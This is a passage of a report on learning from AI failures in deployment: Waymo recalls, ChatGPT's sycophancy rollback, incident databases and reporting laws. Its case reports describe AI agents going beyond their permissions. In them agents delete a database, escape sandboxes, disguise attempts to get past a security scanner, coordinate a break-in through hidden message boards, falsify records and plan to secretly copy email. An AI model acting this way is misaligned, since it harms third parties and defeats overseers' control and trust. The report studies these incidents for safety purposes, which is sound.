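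Waymo stopped freeway rides the next day and in June decided to recall 3,871 cars. It gave two causes in the recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The remedy addressed both causes and added some protection in case they recurred. The new software slows the car when it detects a possible construction zone, and Waymo enabled its remote workers to do more to help a car that had entered one. Cars began returning to the freeways on 25 June, nine days after Waymo started installing the software. The company extended its freeway service to Austin in September.

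The incursions resumed in the autumn. California's Department of Motor Vehicles reported that three Waymo cars had driven into a construction zone on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 11 November, the department banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the new incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action over those in May (CBS News, 2026, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its cities. It still operates on ordinary streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week.

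The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) describes two more recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November. One covers closed freeway lanes, and Waymo is still developing the remedy. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), from the car enthusiasts' site AutoSpies, reports that the filing lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision. The article puts the number of recalled cars at 4,488, including some with Waymo's newer, sixth-generation system.

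The other recall followed a collision in May at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer, and the car drove forward and hit another vehicle. Uber's software had likewise discarded information it already had, in that case Herzberg's earlier positions. Waymo finished updating its cars for the May fault on 6 November.

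### Why the average hides these failures

The school-bus violations and the freeway incursions caused no reported collisions, so they do not appear in Waymo's crash statistics. In engineering terms, they were hazards that did not lead to harm, like the delivery robot speeding along an empty pavement. The freeway incursions would have been excluded anyway, because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets.

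Waymo's average would have changed little even if these failures had hurt people. If each of the 13 freeway incursions in April and May, and each of the 19 violations that Austin initially reported, had injured someone, Waymo's total would have risen from 183 injury crashes to 215, and its advantage over human drivers would have fallen from 82 to 79 per cent. The cars would still have looked much safer than human drivers on average, although 32 road workers, children and others would have been injured in situations that any driver should handle.

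An average also gives little information about severity or about who is exposed. A car that hits a road worker at freeway speed will probably kill them, whereas many injury crashes in the statistics are minor. A fleet can also make a city's streets safer overall while making closed lanes more dangerous for the people working in them. Human drivers enter closed lanes too, so investigators would need to compare their rate with Waymo's to find out whether its fleet increases this danger.

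The failures also tend to come in clusters. Waymo's cars run the same software, so when one car mishandles a scene, others that encounter it will often mishandle it too, whereas one human driver's lapse does not make the next driver more likely to have the same one. Because of this shared software, five cars entered Phoenix construction zones on one day and seven entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on another. A calculation that treats each mile as an independent trial underestimates the chance of many failures at once.

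During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dead traffic lights and waited for help, although Waymo had programmed them to treat such lights as junctions where everyone stops and takes turns. The remote assistance service could not keep up with the requests. *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, GSMinfo's Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that cars stood still for two minutes or more on nearly 1,600 occasions that day. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and people had to move about 60 cars by hand. A remote worker can easily help one car, but the service could protect the whole fleet only if the cars did not all need help at once.

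Shared software also lets engineers correct a known fault in thousands of cars within two weeks, which nobody can do with human drivers. The benefit depends on whether the correction works.

### Checking a fix on the road

Waymo tested its school-bus update before releasing it, but the violations continued. The tests were not necessarily careless. Engineers develop a fix for the causes they have found and naturally test it on scenes like the ones that went wrong. Passing those tests is good evidence that the fix removed the known cause, but much weaker evidence that it removed the hazard. A car can reach the same hazard in another way, as the one in Austin did because of a remote worker's mistake.

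Construction zones make this harder because each one is different. Crews space cones differently, police cars block different lanes, and signs may be missing or hidden behind a lorry. Engineers can reconstruct the 13 spring incursions in a simulator and vary them, but they choose the variations. The NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another rare scene, in which Waymo's cars might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop. A company that learns from such scenes as they occur will steadily improve at handling the ones its cars have already met.

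The same statistics that limit testing before release apply to a fix. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars pass fewer than one stopped school bus in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation. A test track cannot easily provide that many realistic encounters, but a fleet of thousands of cars may well provide them during a school term. The count starts again with each new release, unless engineers can argue that the changes do not affect the cars' behaviour near buses. That argument is risky, because in the August 2025 release a general change to the cars' predictions led them to drive past stopped buses.

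Someone other than the developer also needs to be able to see the failures. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing their stop arms, so the district could count violations before and after the update without relying on Waymo. Closed freeway lanes have no such camera network. The federal reporting order covers crashes, but not a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anything. Regulators then depend on the police, passengers and what the company tells them, and the Cruise case shows how badly relying on the company can go. UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless vehicles, calls for companies to track such warning signs as well as crashes, but a company's own tracking does not give outsiders a count.

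Checks also help most when they come soon after a release. NHTSA opened its query into the school-bus fix almost a year after the update, although its original inquiry had continued in the meantime. California acted within a week of the November incursions, and Waymo must show that its corrections work before the ban ends. That will be difficult because the incursions were rare even when Waymo's whole freeway service was running. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel, but this smaller number of cars could drive for months without meeting the kind of closure that its software still gets wrong.

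## Case reports from chatbots and software agents

Outsiders can calculate Waymo's crash rate because the company publishes its mileage. Developers of chatbots and software agents rarely publish comparable figures. Most public knowledge of how these systems fail in use comes from case reports, in which a developer, a user or an investigator describes a single event. One case proves that a failure is possible, and a detailed report can show how it happened and which check should have caught it. But readers cannot work out how often the failure happens, because the report does not include a count of similar uses. Developers also write many of the reports themselves and decide what to include.

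### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that users, AI experts and former executives soon complained that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI agreed that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

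OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks on the update. The update had generally done well on stored sets of questions about mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. The safety tests mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users who have the old one. People seemed to like the update. Some expert staff who tried the model before release said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

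OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy internally for some time, and its guidelines for the model discouraged it, but the company had no pre-release test for it. The A/B test was a poor substitute because it counted thumbs-up ratings from users, which had also been part of the reward in training. Such feedback can favour agreeable answers, as OpenAI acknowledges, so a more flattering model could do better in both training and the test.

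OpenAI initially said that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Its account does not include an experiment that removes the changes one at a time, or a measure of how much more often the new version flattered people, so it is better evidence about OpenAI's review process than about what went wrong in training.

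After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also planned an early trial for volunteers, promised to announce even subtle updates, and committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when the test results look good. The last commitment is the most important, because sycophancy tests should catch another flattering model but can't catch a fault that nobody has thought to measure. It will be hard to apply, because most releases probably leave some tester uneasy, and OpenAI did not specify how much unease should block a release.

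### A deleted database

Replit sells a coding agent that builds and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with it and posting about his progress on X. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the application's production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin had told it not to change anything without his permission. When he asked about recovering the data, the agent told him it was impossible, but he tried anyway and got the data back.

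Coding benchmarks could not have warned him. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains no live customer data for an agent to destroy.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically keep the development database separate from the live one, and was working on a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. The separation protects the live database even if the model doesn't follow instructions. Lemkin had stated a safety constraint, in Leveson's sense, but only the model's tendency to follow instructions enforced it.

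The agent later wrote that it had "panicked". This is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its actions whether or not the explanation is true. Most public information about the case comes from Lemkin's and Masad's posts, which show that the deletion happened and that a barrier was missing, but not why the model acted as it did.

### A model that kept trying

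In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work on a single task for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, in use, the model did things that the company's tests for shorter tasks had not revealed.

An AI agent was given a task from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest rules asked for submissions to a public website, and the agent followed those instead. It was working in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should have blocked outside access, but after an hour it found a way out. Earlier models had given up on the submission before finding a weakness, which is partly why the sandbox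 had looked secure.

OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method. At least six later record-setting entries cite it.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised its next attempt and told the user it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI notes that controls that check one action at a time can miss such behaviour, because each step may look acceptable even when the whole sequence is not.

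OpenAI paused access to the model, built tests from these failures, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has reviewed it. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the missed ones as low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command had no effect because it timed out. Safety engineers would normally rate such a near miss by what it could have done, and OpenAI does not explain how it made its rating.

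OpenAI wrote in the same account, dated 20 July 2026, that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since it began restoring access. That day, its investigators linked OpenAI agents to a break-in at another company.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a popular website for sharing AI models and data. The agents that broke into its systems were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI wanted to know what its models could do, so it ran them without many of the safeguards it applies to released products. It relied on sandboxes, which its staff had tested, to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another.

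*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that began on 8 July. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

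Many agents had impossible tasks and began looking for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and by the next afternoon agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. They obtained some private data and credentials for several internal systems. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the shared service, and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to look for clues about how the automatic scorer worked.

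None of this improved the agents' scores. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained an answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so an agent that already had the right answer by cheating could simply have submitted it.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) presents OpenAI's own findings. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When OpenAI went back through the records after the break-in, it found that two behaviours had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model: attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems, which the training had reinforced, and unauthorised messages between agents.

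OpenAI had also received more direct warnings, several of which it missed or failed to act on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents brought down the shared service. The security team closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. The leaders of that response did not realise that agents had been using the service to communicate, so they allowed the tests to restart. Agents had a new message board running by 8 July, the day OpenAI completed the rebuild. As with Waymo's school-bus update, the repair removed a known cause but left the hazard in place.

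Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off three days later, when its agents were also gaining control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realized it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

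OpenAI already used software to monitor models' written reasoning in much of its training and internal coding work, but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This may overstate how well the monitor would detect future incidents, because OpenAI's researchers now know what this kind of incident looks like. Even so, the attack is strong evidence that OpenAI should have monitored its tests. In another check after the event, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software reduced the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The attack is therefore weak evidence of what customers would encounter.

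OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff must stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also isolating test environments more strictly and training models to stop when a task is impossible.

Wijk and colleagues' investigation is valuable because they do not work for OpenAI, but it was narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they spent six days at the company, which had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. They did not assess the earlier warnings, the takeover of OpenAI's own systems or the proposed remedies. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, although they say they disclosed any removal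 that was important to their conclusions.

The roughly 1,300 transcripts were also too long for three people to read. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, and they cannot rule out that it misled them. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Agents had falsified parts of the record in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, mostly in small and obvious tests. The main counts are probably about right, because Wijk and colleagues traced 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them and found nearly all of those agents in their data. Their account of the agents' reasons is less certain.

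METR wants investigations to go further. It proposes that outside researchers try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that this could take months.

### Why testing one agent at a time missed it

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was especially worried that the thousand agents in the incident, by communicating with one another, had produced behaviour that no single agent could have produced. He told Politico this in an interview relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. The experts Politico consulted want developers to test agents in large groups instead of one by one.

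The agents' records support Russell's point. Some agents gave up their chance of completing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the others. An agent tested alone has no reason to do this, because no other agent can use the result. Agents also weakened one another's restraint. In OpenAI's account, one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because this went beyond its task. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated it as authorisation and continued. The first agent might have stopped if it had been tested alone, and the tester would then have recorded good behaviour.

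Running more agents makes a rare behaviour more likely to appear, even before the agents influence one another. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board. A developer who tests 1,000 agents separately has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing none do it. Among 30,000 agents running together, the chance that at least one does is about 95 per cent. Once a board exists, the other agents no longer behave independently. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board as the attack sped up, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. A few agents refused and left.

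Testing agents separately would still have been useful. The attack began when individual agents tried to cheat on impossible tasks. Testing one agent could have revealed that tendency, though not how hundreds of agents with that tendency would behave.

The case for group tests is stronger because OpenAI now trains some models in groups. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, has explained that it gives these models tools for messaging other agents and encourages them to pursue goals together, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messages came from this kind of training. But group tests are expensive, and a test of 100 agents may not predict what 10,000 will do. Group tests also need better containment than tests of one agent, and the sandboxes failed when ExploitGym accidentally became a large group test.

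### Tests that reached real systems

Engineers usually test a product where a failure will not hurt anyone outside the test, as when a crash test destroys a car and a dummy. But when an AI agent being tested reaches another company's computers, the test has become a deployment, and the people affected have not agreed to it. A test of hacking skill may also run the model without its usual safeguards, which exposes those people to a more dangerous version than any customer would receive.

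OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, each involving unauthorised access to a different organisation's systems. The models, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, were looking for hidden information in simulated computer systems, but a mistake in the set-up of an outside company's test environment had left them connected to the internet. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise.

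The earliest incident happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and suspended all its cybersecurity tests that day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July. Two of the three had not noticed the intrusion, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. This time the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so a better-sealed environment would not have helped unless they had also dropped that part of the test. They needed limits on what the model could do online and someone able to stop it in time. Meta also disclosed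 that its models had reached outside networks during internal tests, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, which described Meta's and Anthropic's incidents as apparently smaller than OpenAI's.

Anthropic set out its corrective steps on 31 August, when it confirmed that testing would resume. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* lists changes to containment, monitoring and the models themselves, along with new rules for outside testers. Anthropic also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security and planned an independent review with METR. The rules for outside testers most directly address the mistake behind the first three incidents. Monitoring matters more for tests like the institute's, where the model needs to be online. Only later tests can establish whether the changes work.

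Anthropic's review is unusual among these cases because it includes the total number of runs examined. The company checked 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and found six affected ones, or about one in 23,500, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler in *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. This is not a failure rate for ordinary use, because the runs were hacking exercises without the usual safeguards. The six runs also came from only three incidents, so they were not independent failures, and the count excludes any affected runs that the review missed.

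Lowenstein Sandler's lawyers thought that two companies' disclosures in nine days established a real risk but not an industry pattern. More disclosures followed, but Anthropic found its incidents because it searched specifically for signs of internet access, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. In September, outside researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had used an obscure German wiki as a message board since May. CBS News puts the number of messages at roughly 18,000.

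Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes a further case, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. After losing the earlier context of its task, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them, so this was a near miss. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from safety training meant to help models resist prompt injection.

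## Incident databases and practitioner surveys

A large collection of case reports can show which failures recur, and developers can search it for mistakes other companies have made. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), Sean McGregor recalls that he began building the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018 because companies were repeating one another's mistakes. It opened to the public in November 2020.

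### How the databases work

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database (AIID), usually a news article. Editors check whether an AI system caused harm or nearly did, and file all reports of the same event under one number. Many entries are allegations, and the editors word the titles to show this. One title states that the TruDi sinus surgery system "was alleged" to have contributed to a patient's stroke.

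*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database's numbering reached 1,618 at the end of July 2026. The database's *Chatbot developers* page includes a later entry that appears to be number 1,783. Of the 148 incidents the editors added between May and July, 27 were scams and 25 were political fakes or influence campaigns. Another 18 involved physical systems such as robotaxis, and 11 involved software agents or cybersecurity. In most of the scams and fakes, the AI tool did what its user wanted, so these entries contain little information about malfunctions.

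The AIID also offers several classification schemes. One, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, separates tangible from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may follow. Classifying incidents is slow work. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted only 214 incidents classified under this scheme.

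The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the same incidents much faster. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it covers 1,600 of them. The model reads the reports and assigns each incident a cause, a type of risk, a risk level under the EU's AI Act, and severity scores for different harms.

For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts classified ten incidents separately, and the researchers compared their answers. They measured agreement on severity with quadratic weighted kappa,

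*κ* = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the average squared difference between the two experts' scores and *D*ₑ is the difference to expect by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1. The experts reached 0.31, so their squared disagreements were still 69 per cent as large as chance would produce.

Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' level of agreement on all five classifications after the researchers improved its instructions. They used the same ten incidents to improve the instructions and to test the result, so the model may do worse on other incidents. The experts also agreed so little on severity that matching them is a low standard, and the tracker's severity scores may be unreliable.

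### Counts and rates

The number of incidents in a database depends on three quantities:

*N* = *U* × *r* × *s*,

where *U* is the number of times people use AI systems, *r* is the number of incidents per use, and *s* is the share of incidents that reach the database. Suppose that use grows fourfold, the incident rate halves, and the share recorded doubles from 5 to 10 per cent. The count then grows fourfold (4 × ½ × 2), although each use has become safer.

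Nobody knows *U* or *s* for AI systems as a whole, but other industries can sometimes estimate *s*. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study that estimated that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the reporting systems of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator.

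The share of AI incidents that get recorded depends heavily on journalists. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance makes the news, but a chatbot that gives one customer a wrong answer usually doesn't. The share also depends on where the database's editors look. They added 101 incidents from August to October 2025, based on the numbers in Atherton (2025), and Atherton counted 108 from November to January. The incident numbering implies 109 from February to April 2026, and the editors added 148 from May to July.

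The last increase, of 36 per cent, partly reflects how entries were collected. Of the 148 entries, 15 concern Kosovo, where Atherton noticed reports of faked videos around an election and searched back through the local press for more. Without those 15, the increase would be 22 per cent. Other new entries describe old events, including a wrongful arrest in 2021 and an earthquake warning that failed in 2023. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

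The entries also differ greatly in size. One covers more than 8,000 people whom the chat service Discord wrongly banned, and another covers Waymo cars entering closed freeway lanes in two states. Another covers a single couple whom scammers deceived with a fake picture of their missing puppy. Two delivery robots that crashed into Chicago bus shelters two days apart count as two separate incidents.

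Definitions vary between databases and over time. McGregor writes that the AIID still constantly refines its criteria. The OECD's monitor also lists "hazards", meaning harms that AI could plausibly cause but has not yet caused. An article that only discusses possible misuse can count as a hazard.

Some researchers look at proportions instead of totals. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, and that systems that generate images, voices or video came to account for about half of all incidents. AI systems did not necessarily become more reliable over that time. For example, if reliability failures made up 50 of 100 incidents in one year and 80 of 400 in a later year, their share would fall from 50 to 20 per cent even though their number rose.

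### Failures in ordinary engineering work

Database entries usually rely on press reports, which often leave out why a system failed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), the published version of a 2020 workshop paper, therefore used official investigations and other detailed accounts to compare three of the research problems from 2016 with real cases.

In one case, a Tesla drove into a lorry in Florida in May 2016, killing the Tesla's driver. Its Autopilot system had failed to distinguish the lorry's white side from the sky. AI safety researchers had studied how to let a person interrupt a machine safely. This driver could have interrupted Autopilot at any time, but he relied on it too much to be ready to act. The NTSB found that the way Tesla monitored his use of the steering wheel did not ensure that he paid attention. Raji and Dobbe saw the same pattern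 at Uber, which recorded its test drivers but did not review the recordings.

Another case was a cancer advice tool that IBM built with the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which cost the hospital $62 million. Privacy laws prevented the developers from accessing patient records, so they used medical guidelines and journal articles instead. The tool's advice was often too general to help doctors. In 2018, a new drug was approved after trials that included only four lung cancer patients. The approval changed the guidelines for that disease, but the tool did not adapt. Raji and Dobbe present the project's closure as a result of these weaknesses, but the failure to adapt to the new drug cannot have contributed, because their source for the closure dates from 2017.

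Raji and Dobbe conclude that AI safety researchers neglect the ordinary engineering work of task design, specification, construction, validation, integration and maintenance. They argue that safety problems are often most pronounced at these stages and that engineers can best address them there.

A few chosen cases cannot establish how many failures start in the organisation and engineering around a model. NTSB investigators also routinely examine a company's management, so they will tend to find organisational causes. Still, later events fit the argument well. A set-up mistake connected Anthropic's test environment to the internet, and a remote worker gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus. Other failures, such as ChatGPT's flattery, had more to do with training, so better engineering practice around a model would not prevent all of them.

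### Developers who build on other people's models

Much of this engineering work is done by people who did not train the model. They download a pre-trained model or rent access to one, adapt it and build it into a product. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 such developers, surveyed 86 others and classified all 874 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) as of 13 January 2025. Most of the developers worked on general software, and about a tenth worked on systems whose failure could kill someone or do major damage.

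Thirteen of the 16 interviewees worried about harmful or biased output. Eight mentioned unreliable models, and eight mentioned leaks of private data. Only six brought up users who rely on a product too much or use it for something it wasn't built for. In the survey, this concern had the lowest average importance score, 4.21 out of 5, although 81 per cent of respondents called it very or extremely important.

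Testing was the most common precaution, and 14 of the 16 developers described some form of it. The quality varied widely. One developer asked the model a few randomly chosen questions, while others combined automatic scoring with human review. One admitted that he tested only for problems he had already seen. Before choosing a model, only five studied information about its risks, and only three considered which users or sensitive information their product might affect. One thought that a model from Meta did not need much ethical scrutiny.

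Fewer than half of the interviewees monitored their models' inputs and outputs after release. In the survey, collecting users' reports of failures was the least frequent practice, and about 13 per cent of respondents never did it. Respondents rated poor documentation and staff shortages as their greatest difficulties. Policies could also be too vague to follow. One developer's company banned "untrusted" third-party software without defining the term, so the team had to decide for itself what counted as untrusted.

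In the AI Incident Database (AIID), half of the incidents involved unreliable models and 31 per cent involved irresponsible or unintended use (an incident could belong to several categories). Gao and colleagues infer that developers pay too little attention to misuse and that their testing may not work well. The comparison between the survey and the database is loose, because the incidents came from other people's systems and the AIID over-represents failures that outsiders can see. A developer may reasonably worry about data leaks even though they make up only 2 per cent of the entries, since a company can keep a leak quiet. The survey scores for the different concerns also ranged only from 4.21 to 4.56.

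The interviews give better evidence of a gap between concern and practice. Developers who worried about harmful output mostly looked for it after choosing a model, when switching to another would be harder. Some may have checked earlier without mentioning it, but a lack of documentation would have made that difficult.

### Teams that run agents

Software agents can do more damage than chatbots because they act on other systems. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in production or in a pilot with real users. They also analysed answers on 86 such systems from a survey they ran between July and October 2025.

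Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark for their agents and relied on A/B tests, user comments and monitoring. Building a benchmark could take months of expert work, and a set of tasks for one client often did not suit the next. Some teams also learned of mistakes only long after they happened. An error by an agent that handled insurance approvals, for example, might be noticed only when a patient's treatment was delayed or someone lost money.

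People did much of the checking of agents' output. Among the 31 survey respondents who described their methods, 74 per cent used human reviewers and 52 per cent used a language model as a judge. All the interviewed teams that used such a judge also had human reviewers. In two of these teams, experts checked the answers on which the judge had low confidence, as well as a random sample of the rest. The random sample can reveal cases where the judge was wrong despite having high confidence.

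The teams also limited what an agent could do. In 68 per cent of the surveyed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. One agent could read the company's systems and write bug reports but could not change anything. Others worked in a sandbox until their changes passed a set of checks, or had only the permissions of their users. About half of the systems served a company's own employees, who could notice errors before customers did.

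These limits are a sensible response to unreliable models, and a read-only agent could not have deleted Jason Lemkin's database. But Pan and colleagues studied only systems that had reached users and did not compare them with failed projects, so they cannot show that the limits caused the systems' success. Many participants came from the researchers' professional networks. Teams may also have relaxed their limits since 2025 as models improved. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had far more freedom than most agents in this survey.

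### Why companies keep incidents private

Pan and colleagues had to promise the teams confidentiality. Companies know more about their own failures than anyone else, but Wei and Heim note that most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would share their records. Few do, and eight years later he blames the law.

A person suing over an injury in an American court generally has to prove harm to win damages. The court can order the company to hand over relevant documents, a process called discovery. An honest internal account of how a product hurt someone therefore helps both the engineers who want to fix it and the lawyers suing the company. McGregor points to a March 2026 trial in which a jury held Meta and Google liable for social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. He thinks companies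 respond to this legal risk by collecting complaints and bug reports without calling them incidents or recording the harm.

McGregor's account of the incentives is plausible, but it includes no measure of how much companies withhold or why. Bad publicity and the cost of investigating could also discourage disclosure. Fear of lawsuits did not stop Anthropic from searching its test records and publishing what it found.

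McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. Engineers would then learn what to change without the company circulating a detailed account of who was hurt. This would protect the company only partly, because American law shields confidential legal advice but not the underlying facts. Other companies would not learn from the incidents, although the AIID was originally created to help them do so.

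He advises governments to begin with AI security incidents. Officials and companies already share information about software weaknesses, and both benefit when those weaknesses are fixed. Collecting evidence of harmful products is politically harder because it can increase powerful companies' liability. Starting with security would help with cases like the attack on Hugging Face, but it would do little for the largest category in Gao and colleagues' study, people harmed by an unreliable system with no attacker involved.

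McGregor takes aviation as a model, where people report mistakes because they expect the system to prevent a recurrence instead of punishing them. American pilots and other aviation workers can report to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes names from the reports. A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the FAA from using these reports in enforcement action, except for information about accidents or crimes. The FAA also waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the person reported them promptly.

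These rules protect reporters from the regulator, whereas the companies McGregor describes fear lawsuits. A closer parallel is the federal law that keeps the NTSB's conclusions about an accident out of civil suits for damages, although both sides can still use the facts its investigators gathered. A similar law for AI could make companies more willing to investigate openly. If it also kept the facts out of court, injured people would find it harder to prove their cases. Wei and Heim find that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability well, and suggest a separate system for each.

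### Legal duties to report

Some AI companies already have to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act imposes two reporting duties, and California's SB 53 imposes another.

| Law | Who reports | What | How fast | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights law | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The national market surveillance authority |
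| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
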